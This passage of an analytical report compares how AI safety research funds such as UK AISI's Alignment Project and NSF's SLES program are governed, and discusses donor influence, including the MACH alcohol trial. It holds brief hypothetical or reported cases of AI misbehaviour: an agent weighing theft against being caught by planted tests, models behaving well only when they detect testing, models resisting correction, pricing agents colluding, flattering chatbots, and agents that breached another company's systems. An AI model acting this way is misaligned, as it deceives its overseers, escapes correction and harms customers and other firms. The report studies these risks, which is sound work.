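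UK AISI also monitors projects much more closely than NSF does once they are funded. It pays monthly in arrears as teams report on their milestones, and a sponsor typically talks to each team every month. If a project drifted from studying deceptive AI to building faster chatbots, the sponsor could notice within weeks. The first report to NSF on an SLES project was due after about nine months.

### A common pool or a shared list

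In SLES, Open Philanthropy could observe the review but had no vote. The Alignment Project's backers have a stronger position, at least formally. UK AISI's *How to apply* allows each of them to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" and to attach its own terms to a grant. Only some backers accept applications from companies, which may receive an investment in exchange for shares instead of the ordinary grant a university gets.

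The Canadian awards are the best evidence of how this worked. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, announced four projects in Canada that would each receive $165,000 for a year and perhaps the same for a second. CIFAR counts them among the sixteen projects in its own research program. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where two of the researchers work, also says the money comes from that program. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute says a two-year grant from the British science department fully supports five researchers.

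If the backers pooled their money, the funder's country would not normally match the grantee's so neatly. UK AISI also distinguishes projects "funded directly by AISI" from the others, and warns that publication rules may depend on the funder. The backers therefore seem to share a list of vetted applications, with at least one backer funding particular projects from it. It is not public whether CIFAR chose its four projects or UK AISI assigned it the Canadian ones.

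Three of the four lead researchers already held chairs in CIFAR's national AI program. CIFAR, as a backer, could have favored people it knew, but a fund looking for strong AI researchers in Canada would find many of them in those chairs.

A backer that picks its own project can still, in effect, end up funding a different one. Suppose UK AISI ranks five proposals from A to E, each costing £450,000, and can afford the first three. If a Canadian backer pays for B, UK AISI spends the money it saved on D. The Canadian gift has in effect added D, which might be a German project on a subject the backer doesn't care about. If the backer had paid for E instead, it would have added E. To add the project it picks, a backer has to pick one that UK AISI would have left out, and the agency's specialists would have had some reason for leaving it out.

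### OpenAI's late contribution

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", but would only increase the number of vetted projects the fund could afford. Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer the grant.

The dates support this for the first round. The agenda had been public since the summer of 2025. UK AISI set a deadline of 15 October for full proposals and planned to decide in November, and OpenAI announced its gift the following February. OpenAI may have been in talks for months before that, but even then it would have been joining a program whose subject others had already settled.

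Late money like this can still do a lot of good. If the £27 million covers 60 awards, the average award is £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 average projects. When a gift just enlarges a planned program, the gain per dollar is *r*, the share of the program that is relevant. In a fund where nearly every project is relevant, each dollar would buy close to a dollar's worth of relevant work, and the agency would already have done the reviewing. This assumes the British government would not have provided the £5.6 million itself.

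By the same reasoning, OpenAI's money did nothing to keep the fund focused on alignment, but it was valuable to the field because someone else had already done so.

### What ten of the projects are about

The table sorts ten awards the same way as the American ones, by the system on which each team will test its methods and the main safety problem it addresses. UK AISI described the first three when it announced the awards, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the next two. The last five are the ELLIS project and CIFAR's four.

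| Project | Institutions | System | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Generative models | Unintended objectives |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale, MIT | Agents in general | Unintended objectives |
| Precision optimization | Stanford | Machine learning in general | Unintended objectives |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford | Machine learning in general | Unintended objectives |
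| (Mis)aligned preferences | Stanford | Agents in general | Unintended objectives |
| Models that notice they are being tested | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Generative models | Verification |
| Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of agents | Toronto | Agents in general | Unintended objectives |
| Retraining models that resist correction | Alberta | Machine learning in general | Unintended objectives |
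| Rare failures of language models | Alberta | Generative models | Verification |
| Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | Toronto | Machine learning in general | None of the four |

These ten are not a random sample of the 60. UK AISI picked three of them to show the range of the portfolio, and four of the others come from a single backer. The counts below show what kinds of work the fund supports, but they aren't a reliable guide to the proportions across all 60.

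| | Alignment Project, 10 of 60 awards | SLES, 21 known projects |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | | |
| Vehicles and robots | 0 | 11 |
| Power grids | 0 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning and agents in general | 3 | 3 |
| Other machine learning in general | 4 | 3 |
| Language and other generative models | 3 | 3 |
| **Safety problem** | | |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 0 | 6 |
| Constraint violation | 0 | 6 |
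| Verification | 2 | 5 |
| Unintended objectives | 7 | 4 |
| None of the four | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the ten projects would count as general theory or methods, so the British fund's relevance doesn't depend on language models alone. The awards stand out for how many start from the possibility that a system will have the wrong goals.

The two portfolios do share some research problems. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a tester who sends 10,000 requests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. The CRASH team has the same difficulty with traffic, but Jiang works on language models from the start.

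Yonatan Kahn's physics project in Toronto is the hardest to classify. Kahn plans to generate artificial data from particle physics, where researchers know exactly which underlying quantities produced each example, and check whether a model trained on the data has learned those quantities. The work could help explain what models learn, but it could equally help developers predict how much better a larger model would be, which Hendrycks and Mazeika would call a capabilities externality. Despite its name, the Alignment Project can drift too, possibly towards basic research on learning.

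### An agent that forgets, and a ball that doesn't stop

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect what people do. Their project applies this research to AI systems, and part of it concerns what they call "memory design". Developers can make an AI system forget, whereas employers can't do this with human employees.

An invented example shows why forgetting might help. A company gives an AI agent 20 payments to process. One is a fake, planted to see whether the agent steals. A successful theft is worth 1 to the agent, and getting caught costs it 50. If it can't tell which payment is fake, the average value of stealing from any one of them is

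(19/20 × 1) − (1/20 × 50) = 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55,

so the agent does better by staying honest.

Now suppose the agent can recognize the fake payment afterwards, perhaps because the money comes back. If it remembers this, it knows that all the remaining payments are real and can steal from them without risk. If the developers erase its memory after every payment, each one looks like the first, and the agent's calculation never changes.

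This safety makes the agent less useful to the company, because an agent that forgets everything can't notice that a supplier has billed twice. Bergemann and Morris want a systematic way to balance capability against safety, and they would have to describe trade-offs like this one. The example also assumes the agent can't recognize the fake payment when it first sees it. The ELLIS team is studying what happens when that assumption fails and a model behaves well only because it has detected a test.

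Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Training is like a ball rolling over hilly ground, where height stands for error. With an ordinary optimizer, the ball loses energy and settles in a valley that is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy. Its position follows a known probability distribution, so researchers may be able to calculate where it is likely to be.

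Suppose two valleys have equally low error. In one, a chatbot has learned to tell people what they like to hear. In the other, it has learned to tell them the truth, which is more complicated. If the first valley covers nine times the area and the distribution depends only on error and area, the chatbot has a 90 percent chance of becoming a flatterer. Developers who knew this could look for a change to the training that gives the truthful valley nine times as much weight, which would make the odds even. With an ordinary optimizer, they might have to estimate the odds by training many chatbots and counting how many become flatterers.

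Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, so measuring the valleys would be far harder than in the example. The distribution also doesn't show which valley is the truthful one. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test whether the method gives any practical control at a meaningful scale. They will also test whether a change to the transformer, the design behind most language models, makes training faster and improves performance. A proposal with that second aim might have had some trouble with NSF's exclusion of safety gained through better performance.

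### Why the British awards differ from the American ones

The British fund came more than two years after the SLES call, when many more researchers had worked with language models. That surely helped some applicants. The ELLIS project, for example, would have been harder to propose in 2023, when fewer models could detect that they were being tested. But Bergemann and Morris's methods are decades old, and a mathematical model of misalignment didn't depend on better language models. The SLES portfolio also changed little between rounds, with vehicles and robots making up about half of each.

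AI Forge is better evidence that timing matters, because DARPA and NSF are using it to seek closely related research with no philanthropic partner on the public record. NSF might well have sought the same research if it had written the SLES call in 2025.

Opening the fund to applicants worldwide let in LawZero and the ELLIS Institute, but it explains less than it might seem to, because four of the ten projects are at Stanford, Yale or MIT, whose professors could have applied to SLES. Foreign applicants also gave UK AISI more proposals to choose from. With 800 applications, it could reject nine in ten and still fill the portfolio with relevant work.

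The wording of the call seems to matter more, as the two invented teams from the discussion of NSF's call illustrate. The warehouse robot team had an advantage in SLES because it could fill in every required section with a calculation. On the British form, it would have had to explain in 500 words how its work bears on systems that *attempt* harmful actions, which a robot that misjudges its braking distance does not do. The bank's interpretability team, with a model that may have learned to give customers welcome but false answers, could have answered easily. UK AISI required every proposal to be relevant to AI safety but did not exclude whole technologies, and it told one applicant that work on computer vision was eligible if it met that requirement.

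Dividing the agenda by discipline may also have made newcomers cheaper to recruit, since Myers found that scientists respond more to calls close to their own work. UK AISI could restate a piece of AI safety as a problem in economics, so Bergemann and Morris did not have to become machine learning researchers to apply.

The effect of the wording is hard to separate from that of the people behind it, since UK AISI's specialists wrote the agenda, read the first applications and helped the finalists revise. If NSF had copied the two British questions into its own call, it would still have sent the proposals to panels drawn from academic fields where a proof about braking distances counts as excellent work, and some of the drift could have returned at that stage. UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, while NSF named four program officers for SLES, each of whom had other programs to run.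 Specialists may also steer a fund toward their own enthusiasms, and the agenda's many questions about debate show how that could begin.

The backers' public statements suggest that they agreed only loosely on their aims, so a shared purpose may not explain why nobody pulled the fund off course. The British government presented alignment as a way to build trust in AI and speed up its adoption. Canada's AI minister talked about the country's economic future, and ARIA hoped for mathematically rigorous assurances to complement its own program. These aims are compatible with alignment research, but a fund built around any one of them could have looked quite different. A fund for public trust in AI, for example, could easily have spent its money on medical software or self-driving cars.

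The backers all joined a fund with a clearly stated subject, and those who wanted something else could stay away. OpenAI and Microsoft announced their support only after the agenda had been public for half a year. The backers' agreement may therefore be more a result of the agenda than a cause of it. The nine outside backers at the launch might have helped shape the text in private, as Open Philanthropy might have in 2022, but no public record shows who asked for what.

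Most plausibly, the British fund kept to its subject mainly because specialist staff inside the agency wrote a narrow call and then applied it themselves. If so, it would probably have done the same with fewer outside backers, though on a smaller scale. Comparing the projects that each backer paid for could test this. If CIFAR's four were about as close to alignment as those the British government paid for, the shared screening probably mattered more than who supplied the money. Judging by the short public descriptions, three of CIFAR's four clearly fit and Kahn's is doubtful, but four projects are too few to settle the question.

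### The 2026 call on many interacting agents

In June 2026 a different group of funders offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of AI agents that interact with each other. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the company, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA as partners, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Applications closed on 8 August. The funders expected to announce winners in the autumn, and no list of awards is public yet.

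AI agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set prices, and each agent is told to earn as much as it legally can. The agents never contact each other, but both learn that a price cut brings a matching cut the next day, so they stop cutting. Customers pay more, and a test of either agent alone would find nothing wrong. The call is for realistic environments in which to study such effects, a science of how groups of agents behave, secure ways for agents to identify themselves and make commitments, and methods of oversight.

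The funders of this call have more control over its subject than any co-funder of SLES had. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the text of the call, lists three papers as its inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation. The government body is one of several partners, and Schmidt Sciences runs operations. As in the Alignment Project, whichever funder pays for a project may add its own conditions.

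Additionality is also one of the funders' selection criteria, under the name "philanthropic fit". Applicants have to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem. A proposal to make one company's shopping agents work together smoothly would do badly, because the company would pay for that itself. A proposal to detect when two companies' agents are keeping prices high would do better, because neither company has much reason to want it. NSF asked SLES applicants a related question, whether their safety gains were a by-product of better performance, but it didn't ask who else might pay.

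Schmidt Sciences funds its multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts and decides on each new gift partly by the team's progress. It can therefore stop funding a project that has drifted from its subject by not making the next gift. Grants run for one or two years, so a Schmidt-funded team with a two-year grant would face that decision once. Open Philanthropy, which had given its money to NSF, could not end funding for an SLES grant this way.

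## Whether a private co-funder is itself a source of drift

The case for a co-funder assumes that an agency left alone may lose sight of a program's purpose. Critics of private money in public research have the opposite worry, that the donor will pull the program toward a purpose of its own. Benkler made this argument about companies. A version that also covers philanthropies runs as follows:

1. Public research money should follow aims that public bodies set openly.
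2. A private donor has aims of its own.
3. A gift for a particular topic steers the agency's money as well as the donor's.
4. Co-funding can therefore move public research away from its public aims.

NSF doesn't fully live up to the principle about public aims, though few people would reject it. In Fisher's account, calls grow out of staff members' interests and what researchers are already submitting. Eight AI companies helped set the agenda for AI Forge, apparently without paying for any of it. A donor would therefore be one influence among many. This is a fairly weak defense of co-funding, since it shows only that the practice is no worse than some things agencies already do. Unlike an administration that changes NSF's priorities, a foundation never has to face voters.

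Donors have their own aims, but those aims may match a public need that the government has neglected. Open Philanthropy could point out that NSF spends about forty times as much on AI research in general as on programs like SLES. It could also cite AI Forge, in which the government asked for research on interpretability and control with no philanthropic involvement on the public record. A critic could reply that Open Philanthropy had spent years funding people who advise the government on AI, so the government's later agreement was not independent. Reporting on Open Philanthropy's work in Washington partly supports this criticism.

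Whether Open Philanthropy steered NSF depends, like the value of its gift, on what NSF would have done otherwise. If NSF would have spent nothing on the subject, Open Philanthropy's $5 million drew $15 million of public money to it. Co-funders hope for this effect and call it additionality, but it is also what critics mean by public money following a private choice. This is awkward for defenders of co-funding, who cannot consistently credit Open Philanthropy with making SLES possible and deny that it steered public money.

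Steering is drift only if it moves research away from its purpose. SLES was new and had no earlier purpose to leave, so any drift would have to be in NSF's AI research as a whole. The effect there was small, since $15 million over two years is $7.5 million a year, slightly under 1 percent of what NSF spends on AI. Within SLES, about half of the known projects involve vehicles and robots, which makes it unlikely that the program was carrying out a private agenda at public expense. A larger gift to an agency with weaker rules could shift research much more.

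### NSF's legal power to accept gifts

Under the U.S. Code's *General authority of Foundation*, NSF may receive and use donated funds only if the donor imposes no restriction except that the money serve one or more of NSF's "general purposes". This condition seems to rule out much of what critics fear. In 2007 Congress added an exception for prize competitions in basic research, where a donor may specify the competition.

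Read literally, this rule would stop a foundation from giving NSF money on the condition that it go to AI safety. It isn't clear how the SLES gift fit the rule. NSF may have decided to run the program and then accepted money from a donor who liked the decision. Or it may have used a different power in the same law, which lets it enter into "contracts or other arrangements" for scientific work. Amazon and the Simons Foundation paid their shares directly to the winning teams, so NSF did not have to receive that money.

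If NSF did use its gift power, the law helps explain why Open Philanthropy had so little control after the call. A donor that can't restrict how its money is used can't insist that half of it go to language models, or take it back if it is disappointed by the awards.

The rule protects the public less than it appears to, because the two sides can agree on the subject before the gift is made. In the Safe Wells example, a foundation that cares about arsenic could spend a year discussing a program with the agency, wait for the announcement, and then make an unrestricted gift. The gift would be lawful even though the foundation had helped choose the topic. The law does prevent a donor from holding the agency to the agreement afterwards. That limits private control, but it also removes a way for a donor to correct drift.

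### The trial of moderate drinking

The clearest case of donors distorting public research is the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) trial, a large randomized trial of how one serving of alcohol a day affects the heart. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), backed the trial.

Staff at the institute began talking to the alcohol industry in 2013, well before NIH chose anyone to run the study. In 2014, scientists proposing it told alcohol executives that it was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". They added that evidence of this quality would be necessary "if alcohol is to be recommended as part of a healthy diet". *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* (Begley and Joseph, 2018) quotes these statements from earlier reporting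 by the *New York Times*. The industry's money then reached the trial through the NIH Foundation, a private body that supports the agency.

The donors included Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard (Healio, 2018). *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2018) gives the planned funding as $67.7 million from private donations and $20 million from NIH. These figures total $87.7 million, less than the $100 million that most reports gave as the cost, but the private share was at least two-thirds of either total.

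NIH suspended enrollment in May 2018 while a working group examined how the trial had come about. The group's findings about the design are the most relevant to drift. The trial had too few patients and too short a follow-up, so it "could show benefits while missing harms". According to *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”*, the design favored short-term effects on the heart.

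A short trial can mislead without anyone falsifying data. Suppose that among 1,000 people, a daily alcoholic drink prevents one heart attack a year from the start. It causes no extra cancers for ten years, then three a year. A six-year trial would find six fewer illnesses among the drinkers. Over 20 years, they would have 20 fewer heart attacks but 30 more cancers, or ten more illnesses in total. A company that sells beer would therefore much prefer a six-year trial to a 20-year one.

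The working group also found that Kenneth Mukamal, the Harvard-affiliated researcher who won the award, had talked with institute staff so often that other applicants could not compete fairly. Those contacts "effectively steered funding" to Mukamal. Some staff had hidden key facts from colleagues, which Francis Collins, then NIH's director, called "a flashing neon" sign. Mukamal's hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, defended him, saying he had led dozens of important studies, and said it would review the findings.

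Anheuser-Busch withdrew its $15 million commitment a few days before the trial ended, saying that doubts about the study could undermine its credibility. NIH's advisory council then voted unanimously to stop the trial, and the agency announced the decision on 15 June, as Scientific American reported. By then NIH had spent $4 million and private donations had covered another $11.8 million. The trial had enrolled 105 people, at a cost of about $150,000 each.

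Later research supports the working group's view that the problem began with the fundraising. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, studied emails among officials, researchers and companies, and traced the biased design to institutional failings. *The emperor has no clothes*, a synthesis of research on the industry that includes their study, concludes that the solicitation itself biased the trial, which its planners designed to avoid showing bad outcomes. The synthesis also describes a comparison of published reviews on alcohol and heart disease, in which every review with industry funding links reported benefits from light drinking, while the rest of the literature was mixed.

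On this account, officials and scientists who wanted the companies' money offered them a favorable design, so the companies didn't have to demand one. A rule that kept donors out of the review, like the one NSF used for SLES, would have applied too late to prevent this.

### How a philanthropy differs from a company

| | MACH | SLES |
|---|---|---|
| Outside share of planned cost | At least two-thirds | A quarter |
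| Donors' interest | A finding that drinking is healthy could raise sales | Concern about the risks of advanced AI |
| Talks before the award | Some staff hid key facts from colleagues | A year of negotiation; NSF named the partners in the call but published no drafts |
| Recipients | One team, whose leader took part in the early talks | At least 21 projects; the Center for AI Safety, which says it advised NSF, leads none of the known ones |
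| Research question | One, with an answer that mattered to the donors | Different for each team |

The number of questions matters as much as the donors' motives. A donor who wants a particular answer can get it by influencing the design of one decisive study, but SLES had no such study. Open Philanthropy had nothing obvious to gain if a Nebraska team's small car turned out to be safer than expected, and no evident way to change how the team measured safety.

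A philanthropy can still have a stake in what researchers conclude. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI by October 2023. An organization that has spent this much on a problem has a reason to prefer evidence that the problem is real.

Suppose a researcher proposes to test whether language models hide their goals from developers, and expects to find that they don't. A funder that worries about deceptive AI might honestly judge the proposal naive and prefer one that looks for better evidence of deception. After ten such choices, the published literature would lean toward finding deception even if every study was sound. This bias would be harder to notice than the bias in research funded by the alcohol industry, since nobody profits from it and the funder believes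 its own reasons.

The early, private talks are the other point of resemblance, although the SLES negotiation involved no known concealment.

### Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington

In October 2023, while SLES was making its first awards, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This was a more direct way for private money to influence the government than co-funding research. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain AI companies immediately.

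The fellowships came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and places them for a year or two. Open Philanthropy had incubated the program and provided almost $3 million for its first class, and Horizon also had other donors. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. He said that fellows and their host offices set their own agendas, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes.

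Zwetsloot's reply addresses donor instructions, but the critics' concern was partly about selection. If a program mostly attracts people who already worry about advanced AI, it can shift the advice Congress gets without telling anyone what to think. The same could happen on an NSF review panel. It is unclear how much this happened with the fellows, and Zwetsloot said Horizon looks for a variety of perspectives.

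In December 2023, *Politico* reported that RAND, a large research organization, had played a key part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, in September 2024 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, and noted that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress.

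In Cruz's paraphrase, RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that he also defended RAND's work as research on "critical topics of the day" that it then shares. The RAND official had made the six recommendations in public testimony about six weeks before Biden signed the order, so anyone could have disputed them. Private drafts are harder to defend because opponents can't respond to text they haven't seen.

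The SLES call probably had a similar history on a much smaller scale, with the Center for AI Safety in RAND's place. In both cases, the donor could influence an official document through an organization it funded, without writing any of it.

On 14 December 2023, the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, raised a related problem in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI safety institute. Leaders of two subcommittees also signed, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the signers were concerned the institute might fund outside organizations without any guarantee that the research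 would be transparent.

The lawmakers also wrote that there was "significant disagreement" among experts about how to define and measure AI safety. NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to AIPressRoom. Five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for comments on standards for testing AI models, though it's unclear whether the letter prompted this.

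The committee worried about public money going to private groups, whereas SLES brought private money into a public program. In both cases, when experts disagree about what safety is, whoever picks the recipients also picks a definition. NSF partly addressed this by publishing its criteria and using outside reviewers, but the people who negotiated the call had already decided that robot safety would count and defense against hackers would not.

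Lazzaro listed the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee among the places where the fellows worked. Leaders of the House committee wrote the letter to NIST two months later, and Cruz, who was on the Senate committee, became one of the network's sharpest critics. Funding a fellow evidently doesn't secure a committee's agreement, though committee staff work for different members, and the fellows may not have worked for Cruz or the leaders who wrote the letter.

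Cruz also wrote to NSF's director in July 2024, asking for a list of everyone working at NSF through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The act lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government, sometimes while still paying them. Cruz objected that agencies need not report these staff loans to the government's central personnel office, and he named Dustin Moskovitz as a funder of AI fellows. He did not mention SLES, although Moskovitz's foundation was one of its announced partners. That announcement made SLES more open about its private funding than the staffing arrangements Cruz objected to.

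### Donors whose money depends on AI companies

Cruz told RAND that Open Philanthropy was "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He was wrong about the source of its money, which came mainly from Good Ventures, but there were financial ties to both companies. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

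The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He therefore held the stake throughout SLES, from the negotiation to the second round of awards, so Open Philanthropy had a backer with a financial interest in AI during the program.

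There is no public sign that the investment affected SLES. Anthropic sells language models, and projects on generative models could have received at most $3.8 million of the known awards. Grantees publish their methods, so Anthropic's competitors can use them too. A financial motive would be hard to distinguish from the stated one, because research that makes language models more reliable serves both the public and the companies that sell them.

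The transfer ended Moskovitz's personal financial interest in the shares, but the charity still has one. If a charity holds $500 million of a company's shares and a piece of safety research lowers their value by 2 percent, the charity loses $10 million, twice the gift to SLES, and has less for future grants. Its staff might never think about this when judging a proposal, but a critic could fairly ask whether it influences them.

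The *Examiner* was mainly concerned with Ben Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House from a Georgetown University center that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic later supported. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from the president and his senior aides. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. The *Examiner* acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so agreement between Buchanan and Anthropic is poor evidence that anyone directed his work.

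Ties of this kind could soon become much more common. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Most of the money would presumably go to other causes, but 2 percent of it would match NSF's entire spending on AI research. Donors on that scale could easily pay for more than a quarter of a government program.

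Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If AI shares collapsed, some of the money for such investigators could disappear.

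The dependence has one advantage, since money for safety would grow when AI companies are growing fastest and there is most to investigate. A public listing also makes shares easier to sell. A foundation that sold its AI shares and diversified would keep the money and lose most of the conflict of interest. One that kept its shares in the hope of higher prices would find its independence harder to defend, especially if it wanted a say in which research the government funds.

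### When outside influence is easiest to defend

Publishing the terms is the easiest safeguard, and NSF did this for SLES. Applicants knew before they applied that the partners could read their proposals but had no vote. Published terms would have done little to protect the alcohol trial, because the damage came from conversations before the award.

Open drafting addresses that problem more directly. NSF could post a draft call for comment, along with a list of its meetings with the donor and the passages the donor suggested. For SLES, this would have shown whether Open Philanthropy asked for more on alignment. It would also have given researchers who study attacks on chatbots a chance to object to the exclusion of security. But it would lengthen a process that already took a year, and donors may be less frank if they expect outsiders to read their suggestions. An agency could keep the talks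 private during drafting and publish the record with the final call. If an agency will accept only one new safeguard, open drafting is probably the most useful, because a donor's influence is greatest before the call exists.

Having several donors helps only if their interests differ. The alcohol trial had at least five corporate donors, all of which sold alcohol. Britain's Alignment Project has a better mix of governments, philanthropies and AI companies, which makes it harder for any one interest to dominate. But a group of foundations could look just as varied even if most of their money came from shares in the same two AI companies. An agency should therefore check its donors' assets as well as their identities.

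Disclosing awards lets outsiders check the result. A useful list would give each project's amount, the donors who funded it, and any other grants its researchers had from those donors. NSF published the SLES awards, but only some abstracts credit Open Philanthropy, and none shows whether a team already had Open Philanthropy's support. With that information, a critic could test for favoritism by comparing the success rate of Open Philanthropy's existing grantees with that of other applicants. NSF would also have to supply the number of unsuccessful applicants in each group, which it could do without naming them.
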